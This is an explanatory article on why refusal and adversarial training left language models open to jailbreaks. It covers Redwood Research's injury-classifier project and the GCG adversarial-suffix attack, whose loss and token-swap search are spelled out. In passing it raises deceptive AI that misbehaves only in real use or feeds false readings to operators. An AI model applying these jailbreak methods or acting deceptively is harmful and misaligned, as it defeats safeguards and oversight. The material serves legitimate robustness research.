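# Why adversarial training and refusal training failed to make language models robust to jailbreaks

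## Refusal training, adversarial training and jailbreaks

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants use refusal training to make them decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model to decline these requests, using examples or reward. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model, or the system around it, to give help it was built to refuse. To make refusals hold up against jailbreaks, developers have used adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them, usually in repeated rounds. The method is older than chat assistants and comes from image recognition.

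### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining on internet text gives a model its knowledge and fluency, but the objective is only to predict the next token, and nothing in it favours declining a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that most later assistants follow, starting from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate them, on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine alternative answers to each prompt in a further set. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In the last step, the language model produced answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language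 model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

When users asked for something potentially harmful, the researchers put helpfulness first in training the resulting model, InstructGPT, and left the harder design decisions that refusal requires to later work. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the same methods can teach refusal. Its developers collected adversarial prompts, paired them with safe answers and added them to the imitation data. They trained a separate reward model for safety and gathered harder adversarial prompts for the reinforcement stage. They also had the model answer prompts preceded by an instruction to be safe, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction removed. Refusal training and adversarial training therefore overlap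 in practice, since collecting prompts written to make the model fail is already a limited form of adversarial training.

Teaching a model to refuse obvious requests takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues (2023), reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model often responds safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. Adding more refusals can make a model decline harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would be useless even though it could not be jailbroken.

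It is also hard to tell from the prompt alone which of the two kinds a request is. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. OpenAI therefore changed the reward for GPT-5 to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this change made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same.

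In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three of the ways developers can teach refusal, using three open models: imitation of examples, imitation of examples that include the reasoning behind a safety decision, and training on preferences between answers. They caution against treating any of these as a solved, reliable defence.

### Average case and worst case

All of these methods optimise an average. Imitation training minimises the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the desired answer across the training examples, and reinforcement learning maximises the average reward across the training prompts. A type of prompt that appears once in 30,000 examples accounts for roughly one 30,000th of such an average. The last stage of InstructGPT's training would have included only one such prompt. Training can therefore greatly improve the average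 while barely changing the model's behaviour on rare prompts.

Suppose, then, that a model fails on 1 in 30,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 97% chance of seeing no failure at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula. If query number *i* out of *n* produces the bad behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

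$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every *p*ᵢ is 1/30,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% over 1,000 queries and 63% over 30,000. Jones and colleagues put the daily traffic of deployed models at more than a billion queries, and a billion queries would produce about 33,000 failures.

That calculation assumes that inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker can search. If each attempt yielded a hint that ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 15 attempts would be enough to pick one input out of 30,000, since 2 to the power of 15 is 32,768. Real searches are much messier, but their success still depends on whether a failure exists and whether anything points towards it. An attacker who finds an input that works nearly every time, so that its own *p* is close to 1, can reuse it or pass it on. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues,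 2022) reports results for both random inputs and deliberate attacks from Redwood Research's project. The project's classifiers missed 2 or 3 injuries in 100,033 random story snippets, while contractors attacking such classifiers at a looser cut-off needed on average between 13 and 44 minutes to find a failure.

### How researchers measure attacks

Robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to break it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge can be a person, another language model or a simple rule, and the choice affects the rate. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues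 (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked by hand that none of their successful attacks had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's probabilities. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attack developed on one model often works on another.

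A static attack, such as a published list of old jailbreaks, is one that the tester fixes in advance and runs unchanged against every defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, and can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email. The standard benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

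Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so the figure for adaptive attacks is the relevant one. It is still only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

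### Adversarial training and the image classifiers

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could change a network's classification of a picture by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and that other networks, including ones trained on different data, often misclassified the altered pictures too. Training on such pictures was an obvious remedy, but finding each one required a slow optimisation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), with an attack that needs only one gradient step.

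The version that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, which for a training set of *m* examples reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x*ᵢ for the *i*th input, such as a photograph, and *y*ᵢ for its correct label. The attacker may add any change δᵢ from the allowed set 𝒮 to each input. The loss *L* grows as the network's answer for the altered input moves away from *y*ᵢ. The inner part of the formula maximizes this loss over the allowed changes to each input, and the outer part minimizes the average of these worst-case losses over the parameters. The sum divided by *m* is the average over the training set, which stands in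 for the average over all the inputs the network might receive. Without the "max" and the δᵢ, the formula describes ordinary training.

For images, the inner search is manageable. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, so 𝒮 is a small box around the original picture. Their search method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the box, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered picture as if it were an ordinary example. The search isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum. But when the researchers started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which suggests that gradient methods get close to the maximum.

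The networks became more robust, but even in this favourable setting the protection was partial. Under the strongest attacks in the researchers' tests, their best model still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. The protection also applied mainly to the kind of change allowed in training. Athalye and colleagues note that the method gives only limited robustness when distance between images is measured differently.

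Most rival defences did worse than adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them made the gradients useless to the attacker, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not work this way, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack, in line with the original claim.

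Researchers who proposed defences responded by running their own adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and circumvented them all with well-known tools. Many of the researchers who had proposed these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero, but in most cases the defence turned out to add nothing over an undefended network.

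The underlying weakness persists. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent on publicly available image models to alter pictures, then showed them to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the aim was to make a model misidentify a person or to get sexual images past a filter, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

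### From pixels to text

To apply the formula to refusals, let *x* be a harmful request and *y* a refusal. It is then hard to say what 𝒮 should contain. The box is justified for images because a tiny change to the pixels of a cat photograph does not change the correct label. Free text has no equivalent box. A person who wants forbidden help can reword the request, translate it, or surround it with pages of other material, and, as Carlini and colleagues observe of jailbreaks, does not need to be stealthy. Ziegler and colleagues therefore put no restriction on their attackers' text. This made the test realistic, but people had to judge every new example because a rewrite could also change whether the passage counted as a failure.

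Searching for adversarial inputs is also harder in text than in images. Pixels vary almost continuously, so a gradient indicates a small step that will help the attacker. Tokens are discrete, so no such small step exists between them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens can take about 10 to the power of 94 forms. The set of allowed pixel values is also vast, but the gradient is a reliable guide for searching it, whereas a small change of wording can alter the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they knew that an adversarial text existed, and the best automated attacks of the time failed to find it.

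Weak attacks are as much a problem for training as for testing. Tramèr and colleagues had already seen that when the attack used to train an image classifier does not reliably find adversarial examples, the classifier will not resist stronger attacks. Adversarial training of a language model would mean minimising the worst-case loss over a set of possible inputs, but developers could neither compute that worst case nor define the set.

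### What people hoped for

Many developers hoped that trained refusals would stop misuse. If a model reliably declined to help with weapons or cyberattacks, a company could offer it to the public with few other safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) mentions this hope but judges that current training techniques are not robust enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safety community had often assumed systems would naturally become robust as they grew more capable. It objects that even superhuman game-playing systems remain highly vulnerable to attack.

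The other hope concerned high-stakes systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic even without a hostile user. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides the alignment problem into two difficulties, a division he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. The first is telling good outputs from bad ones at all, and the second is avoiding rare catastrophes. Ziegler and his colleagues assumed the first was solved and worked on the second. In their setting, people can recognise a catastrophic output when they examine it, but they can examine only tens of thousands of outputs during training, and the system will produce hundreds of millions in use. Adversarial training would have to find and remove the failures before the system was deployed.

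## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2021 to 2022

Redwood Research, then a new nonprofit working on AI alignment, tried to reach this kind of reliability on a small scale. In August 2021 it began a project to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it would never continue a story by describing an injury. Paul Christiano had suggested a similar project, and Buck Shlegeris announced Redwood's that September in *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021). By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

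### Why a story task stood in for a catastrophe

Shlegeris described a future in which developers have a very powerful system and know of some behaviour it must never show, such as killing everyone or deceiving its creators. Human examiners could judge only a small share of its outputs, so the developers would need a check that needs far fewer resources but still catches every dangerous output. The check could reject many harmless outputs, as long as enough good output remained for the system to be useful.

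A rule against injuries in stories has this structure on a small scale. Contractors can recognise an injury without special training, so they could serve as the human examiners, and fairly small models can do the task reasonably well. The team wanted a task where no program could settle the question, in this case whether a sentence implies an injury. Ziegler told AXRP that researchers with an automatic check may be tempted to run it far more often than they could consult a human judge.

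Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to answer yes if, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. The stories were fan fiction, and some of their characters were hard to classify. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the labellers had to ask about vampires and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg.

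Shlegeris did not set an exact reliability target. He wanted enough nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines) that the team would have to "do something novel and interesting" to get there. The first practical goal was a filter good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury in the output. Once the team knew of no remaining failures, it planned to offer outsiders a bounty for finding one.

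Ziegler, who posts online as dmz, later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the team believed success would have been the first demonstration that a deep learning system could avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. Success would presumably have required new methods, and the team could then have removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered.

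### The generator and the filter

The generator was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, it generated a fourth. The classifier, which had 304 million parameters, took all four sentences as input and scored from 0 to 1 how likely the fourth was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, stopping after 100 attempts. Companies later added broadly similar output filters to their chat assistants. Shlegeris had planned for the team to train the generator itself to write safe sentences next, using the classifier to provide the reward, but the published work covers only the filter.

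Only 2.4% of a random sample of the generator's output described an injury, so the team searched for likely injuries to include in the training data. It used rules of thumb, such as looking for the word "sliced" where a weapon was mentioned and food was not. This raised the share of injuries to 10% among 166,210 labelled snippets, each with a three-sentence prompt and a one-sentence completion. Early on, the team also mistakenly picked the generator's training stories in alphabetical order of file path, so most of them were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in a prompt had to give his name, the generator made it "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler accepted that, as a result, the tests on ordinary stories may have covered only a particular kind of injury.

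The threshold determined how strict the filter was, and the team measured how much filtering reduced the quality of completions. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered completions in pairs and chose the better one, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 50% for the filtered generator would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which it was confident, at the 95% level, that the score stayed above 48%.

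That threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier rated as more likely than that to contain an injury. It rejected between 50% and 60% of the sentences that the generator proposed, including many harmless ones, but the filtered stories still scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on 5,000 fresh prompts. The strict filter did little damage here partly because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ziegler for AXRP, contrasted this with Go, where a player has to keep to a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a strict filter would significantly damage performance on a task of that sort.

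### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score was below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. Because they saw the score and not just a verdict, they could tell whether a change was bringing the snippet closer to that threshold. This round produced 1,492 training examples.

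In the second round, the team had OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrase these examples, discarded the versions that the classifier already caught, and asked people to label the rest. People can label a snippet much faster than they can invent one. The round added 12,514 examples, of which 21% still contained an injury.

For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors rewrite existing violent snippets so that the injury remained but the classifier's score fell below 5%. The tool used the classifier's gradients to find the tokens likely to affect the score most, and highlighted them in yellow. Clicking on a token opened a menu of replacements that a separate language model had proposed as plausible in context, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In terms of Mądry's formula, the contractors were carrying out the inner maximisation over free text, guided by gradients.

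Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one such attack, on a classifier already trained on the first round's examples. The starting snippet, about a search for survivors among ruined buildings and many bodies, scored 0.67. Eight minutes of mostly suggested replacements at the beginning of the prompt lowered the score to 0.27, and seven minutes later it was 0.066. It rose to 0.11 when the attacker added a clause by hand, then fell to 0.0059 after a batch of suggested words. The attacker kept alternating between rewriting by hand to keep the story coherent and using the menu to lower the score, and submitted the snippet after 23 minutes with a score of 0.002.

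The team relied on people because only they could check that a rewritten snippet still contained an injury. Ziegler pointed out that if another model could do that reliably, the team should have used that model as its classifier. Shlegeris had run into the same problem early on and called it a "no free lunch" theorem. Any program that finds snippets the classifier is likely to get wrong could also run alongside the classifier and improve its classifications. The team still tried several automatic attacks from the research literature, but Ziegler found many of them not very good.

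After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had gathered so far. To compare the four classifiers fairly, it kept the number of training examples the same by removing one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added.

### Results on ordinary stories and under attack

Ziegler loosely connected the team's two measures of reliability with two ways a deceptive AI system might fail. The system might misbehave at random, so rarely that nothing would show up in training, and a large random sample tests for that. It might also wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, and the team used deliberate attacks to test behaviour under that kind of change.

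The random sample held 2,447 snippets with injuries. Even the baseline classifier, which had never seen an adversarial example, missed only two of them.

| Classifier, by training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Estimated failure rate after filtering | Quality (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only (baseline) | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0030% | 49.3% |
| + examples written by hand | 0.208% | 3 | 0.0049% | 49.6% |
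| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0034% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites (final) | 0.18% | 2 | 0.0022% | 49.4% |

The failure rate is the chance that the whole system, after filtering, still produces an injury. The share of injuries among the accepted snippets in the sample would be a biased estimate of it. Suppose a prompt stops in the middle of a fight, and the classifier accepts only one in 20 of the sentences that the generator proposes. In use, the system keeps drawing until it has an accepted sentence, so this prompt produces as many outputs as any other, and the classifier has had about 20 chances to make a mistake. In the sample, where each prompt has only one completion, such prompts rarely appear among the accepted snippets. The team corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight:

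$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Here *A* is the set of accepted snippets, each a prompt *x* with a completion *y*. The label *c* is 1 if the labellers found an injury and 0 otherwise. The share of completions of *x* that the classifier accepts is *p*(*x*), which the team estimated from 100 sampled completions. The fight scene gets a weight of 20.

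The apparent drop in failure rate from the first classifier to the last in the table is based on two or three misses, too few to show a real improvement. A count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7, so adversarial training could have made random failures several times rarer or several times more common, undetected. All the classifiers miss more injuries at looser thresholds, where a difference would be easier to see. The team compared them at 20 thresholds up to 10% and found no meaningful difference.

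The four classifiers together missed only four distinct snippets, and the researchers judged only one of these to be a clear injury, a passing mention of a character's death. The final classifier caught that one. It missed an implied death in the distant past, which the other three also missed, and a remark that a man had not looked well when the speaker last saw him, which might have meant that he was drunk.

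The training made the classifier measurably harder to attack. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes. In the main test, the team randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day and did not tell them which one they were attacking. The final classifier also resisted attacks written for earlier classifiers. Attacks written for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

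The gain was real, at least for this style of attack, but small compared with the original goal of a filter that nobody could get past. A contractor could still get past the classifier in less than half an hour.

The estimate of how much the tool helped changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the team described an informal trial with a single contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. The final version replaced this trial with a comparison across contractors, in which the tool made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. It also includes a failure much more blatant than those the contractors had usually found, which took one of the researchers about an hour to produce with the tool. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022.

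### The reassessment of September 2022

Ziegler told AXRP in August that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In the post of 17 September, dmz wrote that the system still failed on randomly drawn prompts, that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of those failures, and that blatant failures remained. The team regretted the tone of its first post about the results, which it now considered too positive and misleading about how much it had accomplished. It added a notice to that post. In a later review on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka called the project reasonable and praised the team for correcting itself in public. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, thought the new post might be too hard on the work.

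Two follow-up findings prompted the change of tone. The team had held out some of the tool-assisted rewrites as a validation set and now scored them against a threshold of 50%, the ordinary dividing line, instead of the strict 0.2%. The classifier rated more than 99% of them harmless, even though 79% of the rewrites it had trained on were labeled as injuries. In the team's words, it had failed to fit the adversarial examples.

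This is compatible with the gains under attack. At the strict 0.2% threshold, the trained classifiers missed very few held-out examples of the kinds they had trained on. Training seems to have raised the scores of such rewrites from just below the threshold to above it, enough to block them, while leaving most far below 50%. On this reading, much of the filter's protection came from the extremely cautious threshold, and the classifier had not learned to recognise the injuries confidently.

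The other finding was a snippet that Nate Thomas, a team member, constructed with the rewriting tools in about 40 minutes. It opens with two characters quietly enjoying a garden. In the completion, a man blurts out a list of military tactics, then his eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, so it would have passed even the strict filter. The team estimated that someone checking the filtered generator's output at random would have to read about 45,000 completions on average to find a failure.

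Thomas had written the completion as well as the prompt, and the story generator would hardly ever have produced that sentence. His snippet therefore shows that the classifier could be fooled, but it is weak evidence of how often the complete system would fail. The team had considered restricting attackers to sentences that the generator was likely to write, but decided against it, partly because the restriction would have made the contractors' work harder and yielded less data. Ziegler also argued that if the worry is that a generator might one day try to get something past its filter, nobody should rely on what the generator usually writes, and the test should measure how hard the filter is to fool.

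### What the team thought had gone wrong

One explanation was that contractors had written mostly borderline examples. The team had told them to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way was to make the injury doubtful. In a typical rewrite, a character's casual remark implies that the person she is talking to slit somebody's throat the day before. The training data had thousands of such cases and hardly any like the exploding eyes, so the team was not surprised that the classifier still missed blatant injuries. The team thought it should have paid contractors to find the worst failures instead. A mix-up with the labelling company added to the problem in the final tests, because labellers had no "Unsure" option and had to label doubtful snippets as injuries or not.

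The team also retrained too rarely. While contractors were gathering examples with the final tools, it updated the classifier they were attacking only once. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and used it repeatedly. If the team had collected examples in many small batches and retrained after each one, the classifier might have learned to block each trick quickly, forcing contractors to explore other kinds of failure.

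The team also suspected a more basic problem, that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising its attackers' writing style and becoming wary of it, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. The rewrites in the published log do read oddly, with stray capitals and words that a story would rarely use. If the suspicion was right, it would explain why the gains appeared under attack and not on ordinary stories. It would also resemble the record of the image classifiers, which were robust mainly to the kind of change they had met in training. The team expected the same difficulty with far more powerful systems, which may learn to resist only the attacks used in training if those attacks are too weak.

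Finally, the team blamed the task, because a classifier that does not understand a sentence can let an injury through by accident, however well it has been trained. Shlegeris had seen this in 2021, when some classifiers passed a story in which priests aim deadly spells at a character and the next lines report only that a few succeeded. When he had smaller language models continue the story, they wrote as if nothing had happened to her. He did not then count such cases as serious failures, though he was unsure whether that was right. In the paper, however, the team counted any injury that the labellers had identified. A larger classifier would have understood more and missed fewer injuries, but the team thought this improvement would have taught them little about alignment.

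The team wanted to work instead on what Ziegler calls competent catastrophes, harmful acts that only a capable system can commit. His example is an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds false readings to the operators. No system does that by accident, and one able to do it should also be able to refrain. For the story task, the team could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a stronger one would fail only by using what it knew about how writers describe injuries. Ziegler also wished that the team had used a narrow definition of injury for the test and a wider one in training, to leave a margin of safety.

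Refusing to give weapons instructions fits this description fairly well, since only a capable model can supply them and it can refuse by simply not answering. One of the team's main reasons for optimism about alignment was that refraining is relatively easy. Refusal training in chat assistants would later test this on a much larger scale.

Even when done well, adversarial training also has the limit that it can only use failures somebody can demonstrate with a specific input. Ziegler and colleagues imagined an attacker who inspects a model's weights and learns that it will misbehave whenever a cryptographic hash of the input begins with a long run of zeros. The attacker would know the model was unsafe but be unable to produce an input that made it fail. The paper proposes research on "relaxed" adversarial training, in which the attacker could submit more general evidence of a failure, but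 the project did not attempt it.

### Whether it was a negative result

The team did not believe it had demonstrated a negative result, because the outcome had many possible causes, including poor choices in its own training process. It concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness "easily" in a difficult setting while making many mistakes. It thought the project gave little evidence about whether the approach would work in easier settings or with better execution. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to high-stakes reliability.

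This is a fair reading of a single experiment with small models and about 6,000 adversarial examples written by people, but it meant the project could not settle the question it had started with. When a commenter asked why the team had stopped if it knew what to fix, Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks. For its next experiments, the team planned to use failures that a program could check, so it would not have to wait for contractors.

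Commenters on the September post also disagreed about whether better reasoning would solve the problem. Quintin Pope gave Thomas's garden snippet to GPT-3, which answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury. Pope then used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This time GPT-3 went through the snippet piece by piece and found the injury. Pope admitted that he had adjusted the wording of the instruction a little, because a more common phrasing often led to confused reasoning.

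Thomas was not surprised, because he had built the snippet to fool one particular classifier and had no reason to expect a different model to fail on it. He replied that the important question was how easily someone with the rewriting tools could find a failure in whichever model was being tested. Pope answered that the attack had carried over to GPT-3, which failed on the snippet when it answered directly, and that reasoning had then corrected the mistake. He reported the same effect for a prompt injection devised against GPT-3 when it answered without reasoning.

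Both of Pope's examples were static attacks, but Thomas was asking for an adaptive one. Pope wondered how hard it would be to attack a classifier that reasons before answering. He noted that the team's tools would not transfer easily, because they needed a single score whose gradient they could follow, and a model that writes out its reasoning ends with a yes or no. Sam Marks suggested training a classifier to read the reasoning together with the story, which would again produce a score to attack. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

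## Automated suffix attacks, 2023

Redwood's contractors had to reread every snippet they changed, because rewording could remove the injury. Someone attacking a chat assistant can leave the harmful request unchanged and add text after it, so nobody has to check that the request has kept its meaning. In principle, a program can search for the added text without human help. Before July 2023, researchers had tried such searches against refusal-trained models and mostly failed.

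### Handmade jailbreaks and weak searches

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Carlini and colleagues described one that worked on ChatGPT, in which the user posed as a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should not say. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that such jailbreaks were brittle and took a lot of human ingenuity. On the project's web page, they added that companies could often patch them easily. One could still hope that enough patches would make a model robust.

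In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA. They let each method place up to 30 tokens in a user's message to make the model produce a given toxic phrase. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases against a LLaMA chat model without safety training. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%.

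These low figures could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on GPT-2, a small older model. They first used brute force to find inputs that made it produce a token with a probability of about one in a million, so every test case had a known solution. ARCA solved 11% of the cases and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 31%. The failure of these attacks was therefore not evidence that a model was robust.

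By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' attacks through images succeeded every time, on every image-reading chat model they tried. They used projected gradient descent on the pixels to make the models produce toxic text they had chosen. They conjectured that a better search over text would succeed too.

### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

A month later, Zou and colleagues published such a search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker appends to a harmful request. Most suffixes look like gibberish, though some contain fragments that read like instructions for how to begin the answer.

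The search needs a quantity to minimise. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target, because a request has many possible answers and the attacker cannot tell which one the model would be most likely to give. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening, a phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. If *q* is the request, *s* the suffix and *t* the target opening, made up of *H* tokens, the loss is

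$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p(t\mid q,s)=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(t_j\mid q,s,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to open its answer by agreeing and restating the request. Once a model has begun by agreeing, it usually goes on to give the answer, and Carlini and colleagues had seen the same with toxic text. The opening includes the restatement because the search could otherwise find a suffix that makes the model agree to something harmless, such as telling a joke.

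Because tokens are discrete, GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. The network receives each token as a list of zeros with a single one, whose place in the list identifies the token. The algorithm treats these entries as if they could vary continuously and computes how the loss would respond to each. If *g*ᵢ,ₐ is the gradient for token *a* at position *i*, the predicted effect of replacing *a* with *b* is

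$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_{i,b}-g_{i,a}.$$

The prediction is rough because the gradient describes only tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the 256 tokens predicted to give the lowest loss. It then picks 512 swaps at random from all the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the true loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

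In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so it evaluated 256,000 candidates in total. With the earlier example's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change a single token of the suffix at each step. The whole GCG run evaluates only about a quarter as many candidates as it would take to try all of those changes at one step. Trying every possible suffix would be infeasible.

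Zou and colleagues acknowledged that GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which also uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. AutoPrompt tries swaps at only one position, chosen in advance, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. They suggested that nobody had found a reliable attack sooner partly because earlier work had concentrated on fooling text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to keep the altered text close to the original, so adding a string of gibberish would have proved little.

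To find one suffix that works on many requests, the algorithm adds up their losses and gradients. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. The attacker can also add up losses over several models, most easily if the models split text into the same tokens. The result can be a universal jailbreak, a suffix that the attacker computes once and attaches to new requests.

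### Results on open models

To measure the attack's success, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful strings, such as threats, and 500 harmful requests on subjects that include cybercrime, discrimination and dangerous advice. A language model without safety training wrote them from the researchers' examples. For a string, the attack succeeded only if the model reproduced it exactly. For a request, it succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, so the attack success rate doesn't measure whether the answers would have been useful.

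All results from Zou and colleagues given here come from the 28 July 2023 version of their paper. With white-box access and a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests against Vicuna and 56% against Llama 2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt. The gap between the methods was wider when the attack had to make the model output an exact string. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings against Vicuna and 57% against Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

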